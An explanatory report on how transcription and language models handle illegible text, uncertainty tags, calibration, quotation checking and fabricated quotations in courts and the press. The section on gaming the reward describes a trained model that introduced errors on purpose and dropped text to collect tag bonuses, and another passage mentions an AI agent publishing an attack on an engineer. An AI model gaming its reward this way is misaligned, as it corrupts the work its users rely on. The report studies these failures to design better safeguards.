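The trained model beat GPT-4o by about 28 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 23. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the lead, and GRPO added about 6 points. The gain over the original Qwen model is less certain. The paper reports an average of 21.53 for that model, but its entire row of results is identical to that of a model ten times as large, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

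He and colleagues describe the result as a gain in "hallucination-free accuracy", but part of it probably comes from learning the answer format. GPT-4o scored only 22.78 on clear characters, lower than on unclear ones. It probably didn't misread most of the clear text, because it scored 180, 167 and 163 on three sets of ordinary document and scene-text tasks, not far from the trained model's 180, 179 and 183. More likely, it sorted the characters in a way that didn't fit the scoring. Counting how often each model invented an unreadable character would separate reduced hallucination from learning the format, but the benchmark's scores combine them.

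Changing the reward gives better evidence about what the training teaches. When He and colleagues rewarded only the clear characters, the model's score on unclear characters fell from 57.25 before GRPO to 44.15, so this training apparently made it worse at handling illegible text. With all three parts of the reward, the score instead rose to 61.34.

The space is a poor choice of mark. A reader who sees "Beau ful" can tell that something is missing, because "Beautiful" is a familiar word. But if the "2." in "warfarin 2.5 mg daily" is unreadable, the output is "warfarin", a wide space and "5 mg daily", which a pharmacist would read as 5 mg. Many programs also reduce several spaces to one when they display or import text, which removes the wide gap. In an account number, a space looks like ordinary grouping of digits. A developer could avoid these problems by training with the same three classes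 and using an explicit sign such as "[illegible]" for the unrecognisable one.

### Tags around doubtful words

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, let the model guess but train it to put tags around words it may have got wrong. This study is separate from VERDICT, the work on drawings of molecules. With curly brackets standing for the tags, the smudged prescription might become "warfarin {5} mg daily". According to the paper's abstract, the model kept its transcription accuracy and reached an F1 score of 0.685 for its tags. The other figures and the details of the method come from a third-party summary of the same title by Paper Notes, which may contain errors.

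A tag means that the model's reading is unreliable, whatever the page looks like. If a word is badly blurred but the model can complete it correctly from context, it should leave the word untagged. An editor following TEI would still mark such a word as unclear, as in the Southey manuscript. Tags like those Guan and colleagues use therefore help someone find errors, but they don't record the condition of the source.

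Whether a model can work out a word from context also matters for tests of abstention. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) describes a test that blurs selected text in scientific figures. Sometimes the rest of the figure reveals the text, as when a model can work out a legend label from its colour. When it doesn't, a truthful model should report that it cannot tell. The blur looks much the same in both cases, so people review each piece of text before the researchers use it.

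Guan and colleagues score the tags as a search for errors. At the level of words,

precision = wrong words inside tags / all words inside tags,

recall = wrong words inside tags / all wrong words,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Text missing from the output counts as inside a tag if it belongs directly beside one. Paper Notes describes four training steps.

1. Run the existing model on images of damaged pages and compare its transcriptions with the correct text.
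2. Insert tags around the errors in the model's own transcriptions. Where it left text out, tag the nearest word.
3. Fine-tune the model on about 48,000 examples. These include clean pages with their correct text, so that the model doesn't learn to copy its own mistakes.
4. Train it further with GRPO on 107,520 images.

Tagging the model's own errors is important because putting tags into the correct text would have trained the model to write words it could not read on the page and then flag them. In the model's own transcriptions, the tags surround the kinds of errors it really makes.

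The reward for a transcription is

*R* = (1 − *e*) + *λ* × *η* × *e* × *F*,

with a minimum of zero. The symbols mean the following.

- *e* is the error rate, the edit distance between the transcription and the correct text, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The term 1 − *e* is therefore the accuracy.
- *F* measures how well the tags cover the errors, from 0 to 1. It is a version of F1 with a setting, *β*, that controls the balance between precision and recall. Guan and colleagues set *β* to 0.5, which gives precision more weight.
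- *λ* sets how much the tags are worth. Its value is 0.9.
- *η* is normally 1. It drops to one half when the lengths of the transcription and the correct text differ by a ratio of more than 1.3.

For the four-word prescription, one wrong word makes *e* 0.25. An untagged "5" scores 0.75, a tagged "5" scores 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.975, and the right dose scores 1. An untagged "[illegible]" also scores 0.75, because it counts as a wrong word. The reward therefore favours tagging a doubtful guess over presenting it as certain, but it gives the model no reason to write "[illegible]" instead of guessing.

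Guan and colleagues tested the model on Blur-OCR, a benchmark of 2,048 images made from Project Gutenberg books. They lowered the resolution of the pages and added noise, blur, textures and covered patches. The table gives word-level results from Paper Notes.

| System | F1 for flagged errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
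| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagged by entropy | 0.410 | 0.840 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.491 | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained to tag | 0.638 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 0.839 |

Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, is another way of using token probabilities. The trained model did much better with almost the same accuracy. However, it had been trained on more than 100,000 images with the same kinds of artificial damage, so results on real archives may be worse. The text of well-known books may also have been in the models' training data, which would make it easier to complete from context than a new prescription.

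The tags had a recall of 0.620, so the model left 38% of its errors untagged. The recall and F1 score together imply a precision of about 0.77. On a damaged page of 500 words, the model would make about 80 errors and tag 50 of them, along with about 15 correct words, leaving 30 errors untagged. At the catch rates in the earlier highlighting example, readers would find about 55% of all errors, compared with 30% without any highlighting. That is a large benefit for someone proofreading a book. But about 7% of the untagged words would still be wrong, so the absence of a tag is weak evidence that a dose is right.

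### Which words get a tag

The reward also sets the amount of doubt at which tagging is worthwhile. The score *F* can be written as

*F* = (1 + *β*²) × tagged errors / (*β*² × all errors + all tagged words).

Suppose the model considers tagging one more word, which has a probability *d* of being wrong. On average, the tag adds (1 + *β*²) × *d* to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. It raises *F* only if

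*d* > *F* / (1 + *β*²).

With *β* at 0.5 and the precision and recall above, *F* is about 0.73, so the limit is about 58%. A model that maximised this reward would tag a word only if it was more likely to be wrong than right, so it would leave a word with a 40% chance of error unmarked. In the earlier example, a gap was justified at a 25% chance of error for a routine word and at 0.1% for a dose.

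A higher *β* favours recall and lowers the limit. Paper Notes reports that precision fell sharply at a *β* of 1.2, F1 dropped to 0.558, and accuracy dropped from 0.839 to 0.814. Changing the reward is therefore a clumsy way to get cautious tagging, and no single value of *β* could suit both the dose and the routine words.

### How a model can game the reward

Models trained with reinforcement learning often earn rewards in ways their designers did not intend. Here, the tag bonus is larger when there are more errors to flag, so a model could make errors on purpose and tag them.

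If *λ* were 1, perfect tags would earn the full reward of 1 no matter how many errors the transcription contained. Guan and colleagues keep *λ* below 1 so that the highest possible reward falls as errors rise. With *λ* at 0.9 and no length penalty, perfect tags earn 0.99 at an error rate of 0.1 and 0.98 at an error rate of 0.2. Paper Notes concludes that an extra error always lowers the reward, even if the model tags it perfectly.

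That is true only if the tags were already perfect. With imperfect tags, a transcription with more errors can earn more:

- error rate 0.1 and *F* = 0.8: 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.972
- error rate 0.2 and *F* = 1: 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.980

The second transcription has twice as many errors and a higher reward. A model can also exploit this in small steps. Suppose it transcribes 100 words, gets 10 wrong and tags 10, of which 8 are wrong and 2 are right. Its reward is 0.972. If it then spoils the two correct words it tagged, it has 12 errors, but every tag now marks an error and the reward rises to 0.984. Removing those two tags instead would give a slightly higher reward, 0.986, but the model would have to know which of its tagged words are right, whereas it can be fairly sure of making a word wrong. In this example, spoiling and tagging a correct word that had no tag would lower the reward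 from 0.972 to 0.971.

The model showed little sign of exploiting this loophole at a *λ* of 0.9, since its accuracy was almost the same as that of the entropy-flagged version. Without the safeguards, it found shortcuts. The table shows the variations listed in Paper Notes.

| Variation | F1 for tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final version | 0.685 | 0.839 |
| *λ* = 1 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| No length penalty | 0.577 | 0.782 |
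| No cold start, reward by character | 0.009 | 0.735 |
| Cold start with random tags, reward by character | 0.298 | 0.752 |
| Cold start with tags by word, reward by character | 0.300 | 0.830 |

With *λ* at 1, the model had the best F1 score in the table because it introduced errors that it could then flag. Its error rate rose from about 16% to 23%. Anyone who compared these systems by F1 alone would therefore choose the one that adds errors to the text.

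Without the length penalty, the model shortened its output. Missing text beside a tag counts as flagged, so the model could skip a difficult passage, tag the next word and get credit for the whole omission. A reader who sees one tagged word has no reason to suspect that a sentence is missing. The penalty only halves the bonus, and only for large differences in length. If the ratio compares the correct text with the output, the model can drop more than a fifth of a page before the penalty applies. A separate marker for omitted text, scored on its own, would address this more directly.

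The bottom rows show that without a cold start, the model almost never produced useful tags, as expected if GRPO can only reinforce what the model already does. Random tags taught it the format but not where to put the tags. The best combination used tags fitted tightly around individual characters in the cold start and a reward that counted whole words. According to Paper Notes, the character-level tags teach the model precise boundaries, and the word-level reward is more forgiving, which gives the model partial success to build on.

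### Withholding a guess or flagging it

Guan et al. and He et al. disagree about what a model should do with text it can only guess. Guan et al. show the guess with a warning, while He et al. remove it.

If a surname in the Uruguayan archive is barely legible, a flagged guess lets an investigator find the page with a search and then examine it, while a gap would leave the page out of the results. A correct guess also saves time, because the reader only has to confirm it.

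A marked guess can also influence the person who checks it. Someone who reads "{5} mg" and then looks at a smudge may see a 5 there, especially if 5 mg is a common dose. If the transcript has a gap instead, the pharmacist has to read the page or phone the prescriber without a suggestion. This is a good reason to withhold the guess when a wrong reading could do serious harm and people tend to accept what the screen shows.

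When software strips out the marks, a tagged "5" becomes a plain "5", which is a fabrication, but "[illegible]" becomes an empty field, which someone will probably notice on a prescription.

An organisation can use gaps in some parts of a document and tagged guesses in others. If the model tags its guesses, a simple program can replace tagged text with "[illegible]" in dose fields and leave it visible elsewhere. If the model leaves gaps instead, the program can't recover the missing guesses. Even with tags, the program can act only on the words that the model tagged. To apply a 99.9% threshold to doses and a 75% threshold to routine words, it needs a confidence score for each reading.

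### Rewards for accurate confidence

Some researchers train a model's stated confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a study of language models, argues that pass-or-fail rewards do not penalise guessing and often make calibration worse. Its method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), scores the model's stated confidence as well as its answer.

A model can be trained to state its confidence accurately with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score only when the model states its true chance of being right. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of reading a dose correctly. If it states a confidence of 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. At 90% the penalty is 0.25, and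 at 100% it is 0.30. Overstating its confidence therefore raises the model's expected penalty, but would have no effect if the reward depended only on the answer.

In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on questions about medical images. They compared RLCR with DCPO, which separates the training signals for confidence and reasoning, and with VL-Calibration, a version for models that take images. They argue that training the answer and the confidence together can interfere with learning the answer. It can also push the stated confidence towards 0 or 1, which makes a threshold less useful.

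Their alternative, DualRead, trains the model only to answer and then freezes it. Small networks estimate confidence from the model's internal states, once just before it starts to answer and again when the answer is complete. The first estimate reflects whether the model is likely to be able to answer the question. The second is specific to the answer given, and also uses the parts of the image that most resemble that answer. DualRead rescales both estimates with temperature scaling and averages their log-odds. It is a kind of probe, and because the model is frozen, the confidence training can't change its answers.

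Xie and colleagues trained two small VLMs on one collection of medical questions, then tested them on 1,061 questions from the same collection and 4,584 from six others. DualRead separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did and was better calibrated. The comparison with RLCR, DCPO and VL-Calibration is less direct, because those methods produce different answers as well as different confidences.

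They also propose a test of whether confidence depends on the image. The test replaces an image with another real one for which the same question has a different answer. The score is the share of cases in which confidence fell, among those where the model was right before the swap and wrong after it. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means that confidence did not respond to the change. A stricter version includes only the cases where the model gave the same answer both times.

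The strict version would suit forms well. An organisation could test a model on pairs of prescriptions that differ only in the dose, one for 50 mg and one for a smudged 60 mg. If the model writes "50 mg" for both with the same confidence, that confidence comes from its prior rather than from what is on the page.

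## Quoting exactly from a text source

A model reading a smudged dose can at best estimate how likely its reading is to be right. But when the source is a text file, software can check whether the quoted words appear in it. An organisation that runs this check before publishing can prevent most fabricated quotations.

Checking a quotation by search requires a source text. A model that quotes from memory writes the words it predicts are most likely, much as a VLM does where the ink has faded away. It may reproduce a famous line perfectly, but nobody can confirm that without finding the speech or book it came from. Failing to find the source doesn't prove the quotation false, since it may not be online, but it is safer to withhold the quotation until someone finds the source.

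### Kinds of misquotation

Suppose the minutes of a council meeting quote two people. The town's engineer said, "As the engineer, I would not call the bridge safe for lorries until we replace the north beam. The inspecters found two cracks in it." The mayor said, "We will find the money by June." A model writing about the meeting could misquote them in six ways.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Made-up quotation | The engineer said, "This bridge will fall within a year." |
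| Paraphrase in quotation marks | The engineer said, "Lorries should stay off the bridge until we fix the beam." |
| Silently corrected word | The engineer said, "The inspectors found two cracks in it." |
| Cut that reverses the meaning | The engineer was ready to "call the bridge safe for lorries". |
| True quotation, wrong person | The engineer said, "We will find the money by June." |
| Relevant passage left out | Asked for everything the engineer said about the beam, the model quotes only her first sentence. |

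The paraphrase is close to what the engineer meant, but readers take quotation marks to mean exact words, and a lawyer may build an argument on a single word. The corrected spelling does little harm here, but the habit of correcting can change a name or a number, as it can with images.

Models can also change a source's meaning outside quotation marks. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes outputs that weaken a source's claim by replacing "confirmed" with "claims", or by adding words such as "supposedly". Checking only the quotations will miss these changes.

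### Checking a quotation against its source

A basic check has four steps.

1. Normalise both texts. Make curly and straight quotation marks the same, do likewise for dashes, and reduce each run of spaces and line breaks to one space. Leave letters, digits and decimal points alone.
2. Search the named source for the exact string.
3. If the search fails, find the closest passage and show how it differs.
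4. If the search succeeds, confirm who said the words and read the sentences around them.

Normalisation can change the meaning of a text. Many programs remove a hyphen at the end of a printed line to rejoin a split word. If a line ends in "re-" and the next begins with "sign", the writer may have meant "re-sign" or "resign", which are nearly opposites. The program also has to allow for legitimate changes to a quotation, such as the square brackets lawyers put around a letter when they change its case, as in "[m]ere".

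A near match should help someone find the passage, but it shouldn't be accepted as an exact quotation. The engineer's first sentence, up to the word "lorries", has 61 characters. Dropping "not" and the space after it removes four characters, so the two versions are about 93% similar. A program that accepted anything above 90% would accept the version without "not", which reverses her meaning.

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, a government lawyer used AI to draft a brief, a written argument for the court. The brief quoted an earlier ruling to show that a court's review "is limited" to the record "before the agency", but the ruling's actual wording is "is typically limited" and "available to the agency". Sixteen of the quotation's 17 words match the ruling, in the same order, but leaving out "typically"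 turns the usual practice into a fixed rule. The quotation also omits a later part of the original sentence, which describes environmental cases as different.

Three other phrases that the brief put in quotation marks, including "must have considered", appear nowhere in that ruling, and a search would find no passage close to them. The brief also cited page 296 of another ruling, which ends on page 295.

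The search must cover only the source the writer names. In a California appeal of December 2025, a lawyer's brief attributed a judge's remarks to the wrong hearing and left out parts of them. The judge had made the remarks at a hearing in a different case. The opinion, reproduced by Counsel Stack (2025), gives the full passage with the missing parts in bold. A search of every transcript the lawyer had might have found most of the words and made the quotation look accurate. The lawyer blamed clerical errors and denied that AI had caused them, and people made such mistakes before AI.

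Language models can help with the last step, because judging context requires reading, but they are less reliable at checking the words themselves. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models that judged whether a cited page supported a legal claim. They sometimes accepted a page because it was on the right topic, even when the quoted words weren't there. With a revised prompt to look for the quoted words and judge whether that specific page supported the claim, recall on the hard examples rose by 9.7 to 27.8 percentage points on one collection and by 6.5 to 35.5 on another. Software can search for the quoted words, so the model only has to judge whether the page supports the claim.

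### Letting software copy the words

A stronger design never lets the model type the quotation. The model only points to a location, and software copies the words from there.

1. Software splits the source into sentences and gives each one a number. It stores the speaker and page with each sentence.
2. The model receives the numbered text and a question. It replies with sentence numbers, or with "none" if no sentence answers the question.
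3. Software checks that those numbers exist.
4. Software copies the sentences into the answer, with the speaker's name, and links them to the surrounding text.

Sentence numbers are easier for a model to cite than character positions, because it can copy a number it sees in the text instead of counting characters. LongCite, an earlier system, trained models to cite supporting sentences by number.

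A model can introduce errors when it retypes a text, even if it was given the right one. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) makes this point about bibliographic databases, where a model can receive a correct record and still corrupt it while processing the search results.

When the model picks the wrong sentence number, the reader gets a real sentence from the source that doesn't answer the question, which is usually easier to notice than an invented one that answers it. The software also has to block quotation marks in the rest of the answer, or the model can still invent a quotation there.

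| Failure | Exact search | Pointing and copying |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up quotation | Catches it | Prevents it |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | Catches it | Prevents it |
| Silently corrected word | Catches it | Prevents it |
| Cut that reverses the meaning | Misses it | Prevents cuts within a sentence, but not between sentences |
| True quotation, wrong person | Misses it, unless the search covers only that person's words | Prevents it if software also copies the name |
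| Relevant passage left out | Misses it | Doesn't prevent it |
| OCR error in the source text | Misses it | Copies it |

In the bridge example, an exact search accepts the shortened quote because "call the bridge safe for lorries" appears word for word in the minutes. Copying whole sentences would have kept the "not". But suppose the engineer had said, "The beam is sound. That is what the contractor told us, and he was wrong." If a model points only to the first sentence, the copy will be accurate but misleading, so the reader needs to see the next sentence too.

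Ellipses make cuts easier to hide. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an automated check that accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if its fragments all occur in the source in the right order. The check ignores fragments shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones. Under these rules, "As the engineer, I would ... call the bridge safe for lorries" passes. A quotation with an invented "never" between two ellipses would also pass, because the word is too short to be checked. These rules were reasonable for measuring how well models copy, but a newspaper or court would need a person to look at every ellipsis.

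### Errors in the text layer

When a source's text is an OCR layer behind a scan, an exact search can only be as accurate as the OCR. If the page gives a bridge's weight limit as 3.5 tonnes but the OCR engine read "35 tonnes", the search matches a quotation with 35 and fails to match the correct one. Pointing to the passage and copying it also gives the wrong limit, with a page number that makes it look checked.

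The same problem can affect a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues replaced the figures and tables in their medical guidelines with transcriptions by GPT-4o, then checked the models' quotations against the resulting text. A quotation from a table could therefore match that text exactly and still differ from the printed guideline.

A system can limit the damage by keeping the transcriber's gaps and flags in the text layer. If the system copies "[illegible] tonnes", the reader knows to look at the page. For passages that matter, the system can also show the part of the scan that the words came from.

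### How often models misquote a supplied source

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 language models on 222 questions about heart disease, cholesterol, blood pressure and diabetes. Each model received sections from four clinical guidelines. The prompt instructed the model to follow every clinical claim with a short, exact quotation and to name the section it came from.

Their check accepted a quotation if it matched the named section character for character, after normalisation, or under the rule for ellipses. Normalisation also ignored capitals, reference markers and table formatting. The table gives the results for seven of the models. Its last column shows how often the quotations supported every part of a claim, among claims with at least one matching quotation.

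| Model | Quotations | Exact match | Match after allowances | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 845 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 713 | 61.7% | 78.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 450 | 55.8% | 66.2% | 36.2% |

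For 11 of the 14 models, at least 94.5% of quotations passed the check. For the other three, all small, between a fifth and a third failed. A single changed word or the wrong section name is enough to fail the check, so a failed quotation isn't always an invented sentence.

Checking every quotation with software would reduce coverage very little for the better models. The software would withhold about 25 of GPT-5.4's 960 quotations and none of Claude Opus 5's. The check is still worth running on a model with a perfect score, because a model with no failures in 1,065 quotations could have a true failure rate of almost 0.3%.

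The last column shows a much larger problem. Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient from 12 weeks' gestation, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation from the guideline supported the aspirin and the reason for it, but didn't mention 12 weeks. A clinician who saw the quotation might assume it supported the whole sentence.

Another language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims. It agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases, although both were study authors. Long claims had less support, but Claude Opus 5 scored below GPT-5.4 on short claims too.

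Claims usually lacked full support because Claude Opus 5 had left out relevant passages from the sections it had read. When a model searched those sections, it found enough further quotations to raise the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1% (here counting all claims, including those without a quotation). A prompt that asked for quotations covering every point helped most of the models to varying degrees, but barely changed the share of quotations that were exact.

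### Quoting without a source

Comparable rates for quotations from memory are harder to find, but *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models produced accurate references to biomedical papers. The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. For the five models first released in 2026, it was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses had every bibliographic detail right.

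These figures cover references, not quotations, so they can't be used as a misquotation rate. A model may reproduce a famous sentence correctly and still get its source wrong. But for an ordinary research paper, a model that can't give the title and authors correctly is unlikely to reproduce a sentence from the middle of it accurately. Most of the fabricated references were new rather than copies of fakes already in circulation, so a list of known fakes would catch few of them.

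Comparison with the results for supplied sources suggests that having the source makes more difference than the choice of model. But the two studies measured different things, so the gap between their results does not show exactly how much supplying a source helps.

### Saying that no passage exists

A model should report when it can't find support for a claim. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they generated every question from a passage in the guidelines. They acknowledge that this setup is close to the best case for the models, which might do worse when the evidence is absent.

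The tests in *Is this Citation on Point?* come nearer, since some cited pages did not support the claim. In one failure it describes, models invented reasons for accepting such pages, for example by asserting that a page "expressly states" something it doesn't. The gains from the revised prompt suggest that models can often recognise missing support when told exactly what to look for. But judging one page is easier than searching a long document and concluding that it contains nothing relevant.

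A direct test would be to ask a model each question twice, once with the full source and once with every passage that answers it removed. A good model would quote the passage the first time and answer "none" the second. Testing only the second version would reward a model that always answers "none".

### Invented quotations in court

Courts provide the best public record of harm from invented quotations, because judges look up what lawyers quote and publish what they find. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (FindLaw's copy), a California appeal court said it published an otherwise unremarkable decision because nearly all the legal quotations in the opening brief were fabricated (21 of 23, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court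 raised them.

Mixon reports in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer wrote the brief with help from ChatGPT, then tried to check it by running it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. The false quotations remained after all three checks. Searching the cited rulings for the exact quoted words would have caught them.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court listed 16 fabricated quotations in one brief, along with five other misstatements. One of the 16 was attributed to the opposing party's brief, which was in the lawyer's case file. The lawyer first claimed to have relied on public versions of the cases. The court checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. It fined her $2,500, partly because her answers were evasive.

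Elrod, the court's chief judge, writes that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. The usual first check, looking up whether a cited case exists, doesn't catch them. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, runs a free tool for this, but Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the tool doesn't check whether the case supports the point. Someone still has to read the case carefully for that, and search the text of the ruling to catch a false quotation.

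Quotations that a model has corrected still need to be checked against the source. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a course on using AI.

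The court in *Fivehouse* chose a lighter penalty, a public reprimand, because the lawyer had already suffered professional consequences. It cited news reports that the Department of Justice had fired him. Clients can also be penalized. In a New York trademark case, a judge entered a default judgment against a company after its lawyer repeatedly filed false citations, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The first of those filings, which the lawyer had put through three rounds of AI review, cited 14 cases that don't exist and misattributed quotations to others.

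The French researcher Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such decisions. It had 2,334 cases by November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The total covers all AI-invented material, including fake cases. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so the database omits quotations that nobody checked.

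LawDistrict, which sells legal document templates online, classified 3,609 errors and found that 53% were fabricated citations and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict Elrod, because courts probably notice a nonexistent case more often than a misquoted sentence from a real one.

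Legal Reader describes the problem as accelerating, with 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 against 526 in all of 2025. Robert's quarterly figures, which aren't limited to the United States, fell from 462 to 435 to 376 cases over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Both can be true if cases rose sharply into early 2026 and then began to fall. Some recent cases may also not have reached the database yet. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI tools and doesn't think the number of cases is large, all things considered.

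### Invented quotations in the press

On 13 February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent. The agent had responded by publishing an attack on him. Two days later the site retracted the article. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), the editor acknowledged that the article had attributed AI-generated quotations to someone "who did not say them". The site later fired the reporter (TheWrap, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*).

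The Ars Technica article presented the quotations as coming from Shambaugh's blog post, but according to his statement in Techdirt, he never wrote them. The post was online, and searching it for each quotation would have taken a few minutes. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* relays the reporter's explanation that he was ill and had used an experimental AI tool to extract verbatim passages. If that is right, he wanted exact copies but used a tool that could produce wording that wasn't in the source.

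In a related failure, The New York Times attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader. The words were an AI-generated summary of his views, according to the correction quoted in Willison (2026). An editor might not suspect such a remark, because a fair summary sounds like something the speaker would say. Searching for it in a transcript of his speech would show that he hadn't said it in those words.

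## How abstention in transcription is scored

Software can score a quotation by searching for it in the source. A transcription of a damaged page is harder to score, because the model may be right to leave some words out. The usual measure, character error rate (CER), counts every gap as an error. In the warfarin example, the marked gap had a higher CER than the doubled dose, and in a shorter line the difference is larger. Suppose the line is "take 50 mg", which has ten characters.

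| Output | Edits | CER |
|---|---|---|
| take 60 mg | 1 substitution | 0.1 |
| take 75 mg | 2 substitutions | 0.2 |
| the number dropped, both spaces kept | 2 deletions | 0.2 |
| take ? mg | 1 substitution, 1 deletion | 0.2 |
| nothing at all | 10 deletions | 1.0 |
| take [illegible] mg | 2 substitutions, 9 insertions | 1.1 |

The line with "[illegible]" scores 11 times as badly as the wrong dose and slightly worse than an empty output, mostly because the mark is so long. A question mark adds a penalty of only 0.2, but a two-digit guess adds at most 0.2, and nothing if it is right, so a model never scores better by using the question mark than by guessing. Some studies divide by the length of the longer text instead, which lowers the score for "[illegible]" only to 0.58.

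A fairer method deletes the mark from the output and the words it stands for from the reference, then calculates CER on the rest. The marked line then has a CER of 0 and a coverage of 80%, because the model transcribed eight of the ten characters. Anyone who uses this method has to report both numbers, because a model could get a perfect CER by marking every difficult word.

A benchmark that compares strings or checks for the right words gives no credit for marking text as unreadable unless its rules or reference text make an exception. It is unclear whether any of the main general-purpose OCR benchmarks of 2026 makes one. Gardella and colleagues say that many such benchmarks consist mostly of clean scans of modern documents, where a model seldom needs to abstain. Their own prompt asked for "[ilegible]", but they don't describe giving credit for it in their scoring. If the reference text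 leaves an unreadable patch blank, that ten-character mark adds ten errors, while an invented six-letter word adds six. Specialist tests such as KIE-HVQA and Blur-OCR reward some way of showing doubt, but a buyer who relies on a general leaderboard should check its scoring code.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The problem also occurs outside transcription. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it. They compare the models to students taking an exam where a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. A student with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from a guess, which is more than a blank earns. Under the same scoring, a model that can barely read a dose also does better on average by guessing than by leaving it blank.

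"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, maths and programming. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. None of the ten is an OCR benchmark.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence the tester wants a model to have before it answers. A model with confidence *p* expects to gain from answering when

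*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p* × (1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*) × *t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. This is Chow's rule expressed as an exam marking scheme.

| Confidence wanted | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip.

Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the threshold in each question of the popular benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests. A separate test has little influence if the scores that developers advertise still reward guessing. Without a stated threshold, the questions also don't specify how cautious a model should be, and a model that scores best under one penalty may not score best under another.

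The penalty for misreading a dose is hard to use in a small test. For example, a system with a 0.1% error rate that reads 400 doses has a 67% chance of making no errors and scoring 400. Each error lowers the score by 1,000 points, so one error would reduce it to −600. The ranking of two good systems may therefore depend on one misread dose, and a benchmark would need many thousands of doses to tell them apart.

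### Later work on the argument

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, also from 2025, accepts the argument and adds that if a reward favours long and confident answers over accurate ones, training will push a model towards detailed fabrications.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the original paper in Nature, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They call a question with stated penalties an "open rubric", and they tested the idea with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results when the questions included no information about scoring. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores.

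| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

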